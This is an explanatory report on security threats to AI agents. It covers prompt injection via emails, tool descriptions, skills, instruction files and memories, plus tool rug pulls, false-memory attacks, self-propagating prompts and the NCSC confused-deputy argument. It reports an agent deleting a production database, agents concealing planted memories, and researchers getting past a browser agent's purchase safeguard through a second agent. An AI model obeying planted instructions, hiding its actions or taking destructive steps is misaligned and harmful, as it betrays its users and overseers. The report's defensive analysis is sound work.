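# AI-Enhanced Attacks on AI Agents and the Threats Specific to Them

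## How AI agents work and where attackers can reach them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. People use agents to answer email, browse the web, write code and handle customer requests, and an agent usually works with the permissions of the person or company it serves. Those permissions make agent security a subject of its own, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can delete files or send that stranger a private document, while a chatbot that does so produces bad text.

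The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the text that the model reads, runs the model's tool calls and enforces any permissions. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, uses the term "harness" for the core loop plus the logic that executes actions.

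### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check who is coming to Thursday's meeting and to answer any email about it. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step. The context contains the developer's system instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and the user's request.

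The model can only generate text, so to check the calendar it generates a message addressed to the calendar tool, with the date as an argument. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the rest of the cycle. The tool's response becomes a new message in the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. In this example, the model reads the calendar entry and calls the email tool. The email tool returns the messages, and the model drafts a reply and calls the tool that sends it. By the last step, the context contains text from the developer, the user and everyone whose email the tool fetched.

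Each message in an agent's conversation carries a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". But as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the software flattens the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and only special markers separate one role from another. The model's architecture does not keep the user's request apart from the text of a fetched email. Developers instead train models to weigh the roles differently. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a tool's output has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside it as information. This behavior depends on training, however, and OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match the spec.

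Hofer and colleagues give an example of the disposition failing. A user asked an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, who else was invited to a networking event. The calendar entry for that day contained text from an attacker, and the agent sent an email to an address the attacker had chosen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to notice. A user asks for a summary of urgent email, and the inbox contains a fake marketing email with hidden purposes. The agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which looks ordinary. A log of the tool calls would expose the attack, but these logs are long and few users read them.

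### Where outsiders can write

An outsider's text can enter the loop wherever the harness adds something that neither the developer nor the user wrote, not only through calendar entries and emails.

| Text | When it enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | When the agent opens them | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, a review or an advertisement there |
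| Emails, invitations, shared documents | When a tool fetches them | Anyone who can send or share them |
| Tool descriptions | Usually before the model's first step | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool |
| Tool outputs | After each call | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on |
| Skills | Name and description at startup, the rest on use | The author of the package |
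| Instruction files | At the start of a session, or when the agent enters a folder | Anyone who can change the project's files |
| Stored memories | At the start of later sessions | Anyone whose text led the agent to save a note |
| Messages from other agents | When the other agent replies | Whoever controls or has misled that agent |

A coding agent encounters many of these in a single folder. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists five: the README (a project's introductory document), the instruction file, skill files, comments in the source code, and the output of commands. Command output is a risk because a tampered test program can print whatever the attacker wants.

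Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Under the MCP specification, the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and argument format. The model chooses tools based on this information. Whoever writes a tool's description therefore writes part of the model's context, and an attacker can hide instructions there, a technique called tool poisoning.

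The specification leaves much to the harness. A server's tool list can change, so a month after installation the model may have access to tools the user never reviewed. Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, describes every such label as a hint that software must distrust unless it comes from a trusted server. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call, and an agent that works unattended has no one present to do so.

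A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a task such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how agents load skills in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads its main file and then any other files it needs. The agent can also run scripts in the folder without loading them into its context. A hostile author can therefore attack through instructions that steer the model or through code that the model may never read. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others before use.

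Memories last longer than any of these. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes itself notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these notes load at the start of every conversation. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note that can keep affecting the agent's work long after the page or email it came from is gone. When agents work in groups, the damage can also spread from one to another. Belcic and Stryker's *What is AI agent security?* describes cascading failures in which one compromised agent's output misleads the next.

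### Why agents trust instruction files

Developers use a plain text instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to tell coding agents how to build, test and style a project's code. According to the AGENTS.md format's website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and an agent will try to run the test commands listed in the file. The file's contents go into the prompt when a session starts and, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes, stay there through the whole loop.

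Agents follow these files because users want them to. OpenAI treats this as delegated authority. In its view, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature implicitly wants it to respect the project's own guidance, and an AGENTS.md file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray file among the downloads. This trust is sensible when the user or a colleague wrote the file, but not when the project came from a stranger or a stranger has proposed a change to it.

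In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility on live workflows in GitHub, the code-hosting service, where agents automatically review pull requests (changes that outsiders propose). In one pair of tests, they delivered the same instruction, to disclose a secret key, by two routes. It failed in all five runs against each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in five out of five when it was in an instruction file that arrived with the pull request. The two tests differed only in how much authority the harness gave the instruction.

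Both instruction-file attacks that the researchers tried succeeded against seven of the nine models, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Those two results don't establish immunity, because zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the model may refuse a suspicious instruction, but the harness is what loads a stranger's file as trusted guidance, so a better model doesn't close that channel. They add that the model cannot tell such a file from one the owner wrote. Since two models still resisted, the content of an instruction seems to affect whether a model follows it, even when the source looks legitimate.

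Instruction files can also carry defences, but the agent may not follow them. Anthropic tells its users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, that nothing enforces it, and that they must use a mechanism in the harness to block an action for certain. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this kind on one open model, gpt-oss-120b. Adding an AGENTS.md that told the agent not to execute scripts found in the project reduced the success rate of attacks planted in the README from 25.7% of sessions to 10.2%.

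### Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking

The attacks described so far all use indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. Writers often compare it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, unlike in indirect prompt injection, where the user is the victim and may never see the attacker's text. A jailbreak tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In direct prompt injection, a user types input meant to override the developer's instructions. The distinction between jailbreaking and indirect injection matters for defence because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can recognise the danger in what a jailbreak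 asks for. An indirect injection may request only an ordinary action, such as sending an email or marking one as read, which is wrong only because the user did not ask for it.

The planted text also doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early injections could be as simple as a direct order to AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. In one example from 2025, an email that looked like routine office business worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT. In OpenAI's analysis, such attacks need both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances). The table above lists sources, and the agent's tools are the sinks. A harness that limits those tools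 can contain an attack that the model fails to detect.

### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate can differ greatly depending on which is counted. Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts in a public competition, where 8,648 of 271,588 succeeded, or about 3%, with rates for individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. Isbarov and colleagues counted scenarios in their test of defences, and all nine pull-request attacks succeeded when no defence was in place. Even with a low rate per attempt, an attacker who can easily make many attempts may be likely to succeed. At 0.5%, two hundred independent attempts would give roughly a 63% chance of at least one success.

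A rate can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's resistance. Day and colleagues split it into two factors:

attack success rate = reachability × compliance

Reachability is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file with the planted text, and compliance is the share of those sessions in which it obeys the text. In one experiment, moving the text from the second level of folders to the third lowered the attack's success rate from 38% to 24%. Compliance stayed near 40%, so the success rate fell because the agent opened the file less often. For an instruction file that the harness loads automatically, reachability is 100%.

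Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's internal weights and can calculate which changes to the text will help. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, as is normal when attacking a commercial model. An attacker without access to the target can still develop an attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on a model or task it was not developed on. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on small open models transferred to new tasks but not to GPT-5.

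An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defence behaves. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may not stop an attacker who studies it first. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

### Who attacks what

Discussions of AI and hacking often conflate three situations. A person may attack an agent, as 464 people did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A person may also use an AI system to attack ordinary software rather than an agent, for instance by finding an unpatched flaw in a web server. Or an AI system may attack an agent, as when Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker model, which wrote injections and revised them based on the target's responses. These situations overlap in practice because an agent's tools are ordinary software.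 Belcic and Stryker therefore distinguish manipulating an agent into misusing a tool from breaking into the tool by conventional means.

Which ways into an agent are new compared with conventional software security? And what changes when the attacker also uses AI to write, test and spread the attacks?

The evidence on these weaknesses varies in kind and strength. Arguments from how models process text can explain why a weakness should exist, and a working exploit proves that a particular product had it on a particular date. Controlled experiments measure success rates, but only for the models and tasks the researchers chose. Competitions and developers' own tests add many more attempts and newer models, though developers have an interest in how their own products perform. Marketplace scans count the suspicious tools and skills on offer, not victims. Case reports and observations of attacks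 in real use come closest to actual harm, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check because the companies involved decide what to publish.

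## The argument that agents are vulnerable in a new way

SQL injection is almost thirty years old, and security engineers now know how to prevent it. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same may never be true of prompt injection. He warned that treating the two as the same problem is dangerous, because the fix that worked for databases has no equivalent inside a language model.

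### Databases and language models

The argument starts from a family of old attacks. In SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows alike, an attacker supplies data and the system runs it as an instruction. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by email address. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command, a visitor who types a piece of SQL can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this:

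`SELECT name FROM customers WHERE email = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database determines the structure of the command without that text, so it only compares the text with the addresses in the email column. If a visitor types an entire database command into the box, the search will find no customer with that address.

The next premise is that this fix works because a database carries out instructions but only stores or compares data. Engineers can therefore put a boundary between the two that holds for every input, including inputs nobody has thought of yet.

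A language model does not process instructions and data separately. It takes in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the recruiter's request. Developers can train the model to favour the real request, mark the CV as data, or scan it for injection attempts. David C argues that these measures all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

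Instructions and data reach a model as the same kind of tokens, but engineers can sometimes add a distinction that a technology lacked. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory as the same kind of bytes, and buffer overflows exploited this for years. Processor designers responded by letting the operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable. The processor can enforce that mark because running an instruction is a definite event, which hardware can check and refuse. Inside a model, obeying a sentence in an email is not a definite event. The sentence changes the probabilities of later tokens, as every sentence in the context does, and the user wants it to, since an assistant that ignored the content of emails would be useless. This is a better reason to doubt that an exact fix will appear than the fact that instructions and data are both tokens.

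### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as code injection. The term "confused deputy" goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The operating system let the compiler write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one customer entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records with debugging output.

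Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own license and the customer's, and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them.

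Some attacks on agents fit this pattern exactly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs security patches on company devices. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. Checking the requester's permissions would have stopped this, so the conventional remedy still works.

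Capabilities work less well for an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The user has granted both permissions, so a stranger's email can get the assistant to forward a confidential contract without exceeding either one. Hardy's compiler always distinguished its two kinds of output and lacked only a way to express the difference. The assistant can mistake the stranger's instructions for the user's, and then use the right capability for the wrong purpose. The word "inherently" adds this susceptibility to the old term "confused deputy". David C advises planning for the worst case, in which an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to its tools.

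### How much the argument proves

These premises concern what anyone can guarantee from inside the model, not how often attacks succeed. A model with no guarantee may still resist most attacks. Models already treat the same instruction differently depending on where it appears, as the Gemini models did in Isbarov and colleagues' tests. Training has therefore produced a kind of boundary, but it is only a tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that gets past it.

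David C mostly keeps to the weaker conclusion. He writes that injection "may never" be totally mitigated, refers to current models, and recommends techniques that make attacks harder. At one point he makes the stronger claim that the risk can't be mitigated, which is consistent with his advice only if "mitigated" means "eliminated".

The weaker conclusion still matters, because an attacker can keep trying until one email works and then send it to everyone whose assistant runs on the same model. Filters that block known phrases help little, because an attacker with a language model can easily keep rewording the attack.

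### Replies to the argument

One reply is that developers can train agents to be more robust. They have lowered hijack rates in some newer models, and a defence can be useful without a guarantee, as spam filters are even though they let some spam through. Whether this reply is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. An occasional successful attack on an agent that sorts newsletters is a nuisance, but even one on an agent that pays invoices may be more than its owner can accept. David C similarly writes that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

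A second reply is that developers can rebuild the boundary in the harness by limiting the agent's tools. This is David C's own main recommendation, so it follows from the argument more than it challenges it. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so under this rule the assistant couldn't either once it had opened the stranger's message. This would protect the contract, but the assistant also couldn't answer the message, which may be what the user wanted. Researchers have designed and tested less restrictive versions.

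A harness that controls only an agent's actions, such as by limiting its tools, also offers little protection against an attacker who wants to change what the user believes. An agent needs no special privilege to leave a line out of a summary, as when one omitted the contract deadline in Dziemian and colleagues' example.

The last reply is that people can be tricked too. Fraudsters talk employees into paying false invoices, and no company can guarantee that it won't happen, so companies limit what each person can approve and require a second signature for large payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar controls for agents, including minimal privileges, separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and human approval before any high-impact action. They also compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, meaning a person who abuses legitimate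 access.

The comparison with employees is useful for choosing methods, but it has limits. The same agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer to agents. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and the same prompt can produce different actions on different occasions, which makes an incident hard to reconstruct. Requiring a second approval also offers less protection when both approvers are copies of one model, because text that fools the first may well fool the second. Overall, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a tighter restriction than most companies place on their staff.

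### Taxonomies of attacks on agents

The NCSC argument covers one weakness, but two broader efforts have tried to list everything an attacker could do to an agent. *AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026 by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts hostile online content by the part of the agent's operation it targets. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), run by an organisation known for its rankings of web vulnerabilities, released a "Top 10" for agentic applications after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, including companies that sell AI security products. *Agentic Security*, by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), defines each entry and gives an example.

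The table shows DeepMind's six targets with the OWASP entries that come closest. The matches are approximate.

| DeepMind target | What the attacker does | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Hides instructions where software reads them and people don't look, such as a page's metadata or an image's pixels | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Reasoning | Slants the wording of a source so that the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion without any instruction | None |
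| Memory and learning | Plants false documents, notes or examples that the agent later relies on | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Action | Gets the agent to leak data, drop its safeguards or start a hostile sub-agent | Tool Misuse & Exploitation |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Triggers harmful collective behaviour, such as many trading agents selling at once | Cascading Failures |
| Human supervisor | Uses the agent's output to tire or mislead the person who approves its actions | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |

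Five OWASP entries don't appear in the table. Unexpected Code Execution overlaps with DeepMind's action category. The other four, which cover stolen or inherited credentials, supply chains, unprotected messages between agents, and "rogue agents", have no DeepMind category of their own. Franklin and colleagues started with the content an agent encounters on the web, while OWASP started with an application that a company has to run, including its passwords and third-party components.

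OWASP's list also includes failures that involve no attacker. Sotiropoulos illustrates the "rogue agents" entry with a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database after inventing a maintenance task for itself.

Slanted wording doesn't closely match any OWASP entry, and it may be the hardest attack to catch because the page contains no instruction for a filter to find. A vendor could publish many pages that call its product the industry standard, and an agent that summarises those pages might recommend it. Franklin and colleagues concede that such traps can be indistinguishable from harmless persuasion. Ordinary marketing also uses slanted wording, so the line between advertising and an attack is unclear.

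The evidence behind DeepMind's categories is uneven. For perception, Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the HTML altered models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. For reasoning, much of the evidence they cite shows only that models are suggestible, not that someone can exploit this. For example, shopping agents in one experiment chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. For chain reactions among agents, their main precedent is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms, not language models, amplified one large automated sale.

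The paper describes its multi-agent and human-supervisor categories as more theoretical than the rest. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper is the better guide here, because it calls one of its own subtypes "currently more hypothetical". In that subtype, an attacker splits a payload into harmless-looking fragments for several agents to reassemble.

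Government agencies place more emphasis on what agent risks have in common with older security problems. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners groups the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Many of its examples, such as an agent that keeps using an authorisation it should have had to renew, would be familiar to any network administrator. The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, since AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. They add that current threat catalogues may miss some attacks unique to agents.

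In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on securing AI agents. NIST acknowledged in its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, that some risks, such as authentication flaws, overlap with those of other software. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who asked for this. Companies that sell agents have an interest in familiar rules, but the allied agencies,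 which have no such interest, gave similar advice.

### Conventional attacks and their agent counterparts

Whether an attack counts as new depends on whether one compares its cause or its remedy. Prompt injection has an old cause, since it is another case of a system treating data as instructions, but it is new in its remedy. Defenders need to know about the remedy, so the table grades each attack by how far earlier defences still apply. "Inherited" means that conventional defences still largely work, "changed" means that they remove only part of the risk, and "new" means that the defence that solved the old problem has no equivalent in the model.

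| Conventional attack | Agent counterpart | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Indirect prompt injection | New | No parameterised query exists for a model's context |
| Stored cross-site scripting, in which a script saved on a page runs in each visitor's browser | Memory poisoning | Changed | Access controls can limit who writes to memory, but an agent can't use a note without reading it |
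| Dependency attacks, which tamper with packages that other software installs | Hostile tools and skills | Changed | Signatures and fixed versions still help, but the harmful part may be plain English that a code scanner misses |
| Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers | Self-replicating prompts that assistants pass on | Changed | Network limits still slow the spread, but there may be no software bug to patch |
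| Phishing | Deceptive messages that target the agent, or reach the user through it | Changed | The deception is old, but an attacker can rehearse it on the same model beforehand |
| Privilege escalation | Misuse of an agent's excessive permissions | Inherited | Minimal privileges and a check on each request still work |

Privilege escalation is the clearest case of an old problem in a new setting. Sotiropoulos describes a developer's assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token, a credential that works like a password. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have few privileges, and an attacker gets that agent to make a private code repository public. A short-lived token limited to one task would have prevented this, as it would in software without a language model.

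Worms have changed more. A conventional worm usually exploits a flaw in a program, and the vendor can end the outbreak by patching the flaw. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a prompt in an email caused connected assistants to leak confidential data and copy the prompt onward, without anyone clicking anything. The assistants were doing their normal work of reading and writing messages. Blocking the spread therefore means restricting what they may forward, which makes them less useful.

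The table has no row for DeepMind's reasoning category because conventional software security has no close counterpart to it. For example, the tone of a paragraph doesn't affect what a database returns. The closest parallels are propaganda, which targets people, and search-engine spam, which targets ranking algorithms.

### Frequency and harm

A taxonomy lists an attack separately whether it has worked once in a laboratory or has thousands of victims. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced its list, another co-lead, Keren Katz, said that companies already face attacks on agents, often without realising they are running agents. The announcement contains no count of those attacks.

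In WASP, a benchmark that Franklin and colleagues cite, simple injections partly took over web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the attackers achieved their full goals much less often. Many of the other categories have no standard benchmark, so nobody knows how well deployed agents would resist those attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that industry reports focus more on people misusing AI platforms than on threats unique to agents.

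Harm is harder still to read off a list, because it depends on what each agent is allowed to do.

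## Demonstrated attacks on tools, memory and agent-to-agent messages

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can read its owner's email and run commands on the owner's computer. In *BrokenClaw Part 7*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) describes asking a copy running on Claude Opus 4.8 to summarise an email. The agent opened a connection that let the email's sender control the machine.

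This proves that OpenClaw 2026.6.1, as the researcher had configured it, was vulnerable in June 2026. It doesn't show how often a typical attacker would succeed, because researchers who look for a way in publish the attempt that worked. The post is the seventh in a series, and earlier parts used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Because the weakness persisted across these model changes, it probably doesn't lie in any one model.

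Over about ten days in July 2026, four teams published research on breaking AI systems. One team forged a click in a browser assistant, another planted false memories by email, a third poisoned a model's training, and the fourth counted how often tools change after users approve them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents the results as four views of the same flaw. All four concern software that people connect to their accounts or code, but they have different causes. For example, a line of code could stop the forged click, but the false memories can't be fixed that way because no line of code can tell them from true ones.

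### Tools that change after approval

Invariant Labs, a security company, drew attention to tool poisoning in April 2025. For example, a server might offer a currency converter whose description includes an instruction for the agent to first read a certain private file and include its contents in the request. The person who installs the tool may see only its name and a short summary, but the model reads the whole description, usually along with those of all the other tools, so the planted text can affect a task that has nothing to do with currencies. The attacker doesn't have to break into the user's computer, because the agent reads the file with its own permissions and sends the contents to the server in an ordinary tool call.

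*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) distinguishes this attack from other prompt injection because it exploits an interface that users and agents already trust. The paper also describes the "rug pull", in which a tool is harmless when the user approves it and becomes malicious later, so even a careful review at installation would find nothing wrong.

Tools often change after approval. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, one of the four July studies, tracked 2,517 connectors for about six weeks. A connector links an assistant to an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox. Over those six weeks, 931 connectors, or 37%, changed their capabilities, permissions or other properties. Their vendors added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that create, edit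 or delete it. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10. Users rarely got a notice or a new request for consent.

These were the vendors' own updates, not attacks, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them. But a rug pull would be hard to notice among so many honest changes. Harnesses could pin the approved version and ask for approval again when it changes, as is usual with software packages. If more than a third of connectors change in six weeks, though, users will get a lot of requests, and many users will probably approve them without checking.

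Connectors can also influence an agent without any change to a tool. ChatGPT added a field for connector instructions that go directly into the model's context, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. The Aleph connector's instructions, for example, direct the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work. The instruction may be well meant, but a reviewer who approves it can't know what the user will be working on when the agent follows it.

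### False memories

Some tests of memory poisoning begin with the hostile note already stored in the agent's memory. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines its memory contamination task this way, with notes such as a false fact or a forged authorisation. These tests measure how much damage a note can do, but not whether an outsider could plant it.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email to a user could plant a false memory in the user's agent and affect its later behavior. Their main target was OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files and loads the core ones at the start of every session. The attacker could not query the agent, see its replies or try again. In one test case, the email planted a false note that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000 (The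 Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026).

An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the note, gave the user no hint of it, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 49 of 56 attacks (87.5%) succeeded when the agent was checking the inbox on a schedule, and 75% succeeded when the user had asked for the check and could read the reply. Attacks succeeded less often against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Sonnet 4.6, at 71.4% for scheduled checks and 48.2% for requested ones.

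The effect lasts beyond the session because the harness reloads the note with the agent's own records, without the email it came from. The model then has no sign that the text came from a tool and should be distrusted. A user who never opens the memory files has no reason to suspect them.

An email that simply asked the agent to save a note and not mention it never worked against the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, but it worked in 78.6% of scheduled runs on Grok 4.1 Fast. The emails that did work on the stronger models came from an attacker model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write them.

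The attack failed most easily when the agent had to hide what it had done. With a user present, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false note in 98.2% of runs but kept its reply free of clues in only 21.4%, because it included its reasoning in the reply. In another test, the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, which cut full successes on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false note in 67.9% of cases, so the request helps only if the user reads the answer and then cleans up the files. On a scheduled run, there may be no user present to make the request.

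Every test started with the email already in an inbox the agent reads. The Hacker News points out that the tests therefore don't account for emails a spam filter would have caught. The models also sometimes declined to act on false notes about cybersecurity, even after saving them.

Attackers can use web pages as well as email. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes how Zenity, another security company, poisoned a browser's history, which the agent doesn't write itself. A malicious site ran quickly through a series of web addresses, so that the history suggested a habit of visiting pornography. An AI browser that summarises the history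 would then give a false account of its user.

The bluntest remedy is to turn memory off. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* recommended this for teams that didn't need memory, after Radware reported a group of flaws in ChatGPT's connectors under the name ZombieAgent.

### Messages between agents

Some harnesses have a sub-agent read risky content instead of the main agent, and run the sub-agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with few permissions. OpenClaw did this for Gmail. *BrokenClaw Part 2* (veganmosfet, 2026) demonstrated an attack in which an email contained one set of instructions inside another. The outer set got the sub-agent to forward the inner set to the main agent, which had more permissions. The main agent followed the forwarded instructions. It downloaded the attacker's code and restarted the program that loads plugins,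 which then ran the code.

The attack worked without a sandbox escape because the sub-agent only had to send a message. Part of the problem was that the harness passed email content to the model as the user's words. veganmosfet asked OpenClaw's developers to pass it as tool output instead, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. OpenClaw's security policy puts prompt injection out of scope, and the software warns users before they install it.

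A second agent can also complete an action that the first agent's safeguards block. Zenity got the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from buying it. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so without any planted prompt.

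Amazon's Rufus probably received what looked like an ordinary request from the account's owner. OpenAI's restriction applied only to OpenAI's own agent, and the request didn't mention it. Testing whether Rufus trusts agents more than people would require comparing its response to the same request from a person.

Agents may be calling other AI systems more often than their users realise. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appear to use a second AI service. A user who chose Claude for its safeguards may also be relying on a model with different safeguards.

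Cohen and colleagues demonstrated self-propagating prompts in 2024, and Zenity presented a newer example in August 2026. Its researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions to open the user's WhatsApp and send every contact an invitation to sign up too. The attack didn't have to break WhatsApp's encryption because the agent used an account that was already logged in. The researchers got past Atlas's filters partly because the filters caught only English-language threats. They also told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake users.

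This chain still depended on people. A branch would have ended if the contact ignored the invitation, and presumably also if they opened the page without an agent. Researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, studied prompts that spread between agents through the files that agents keep and reload, which combines self-propagation with memory poisoning. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero. A harder test would use prompts that an attacker wrote with the warning in mind.

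### Coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is software that tests code, and often publishes it, when someone proposes a change. Some projects let an agent in the pipeline review these changes, as in Isbarov and colleagues' tests, or respond to bug reports and feature requests. On a public project, almost anyone can write the text the agent reads, and the pipeline may hold credentials that allow changes to the repository.

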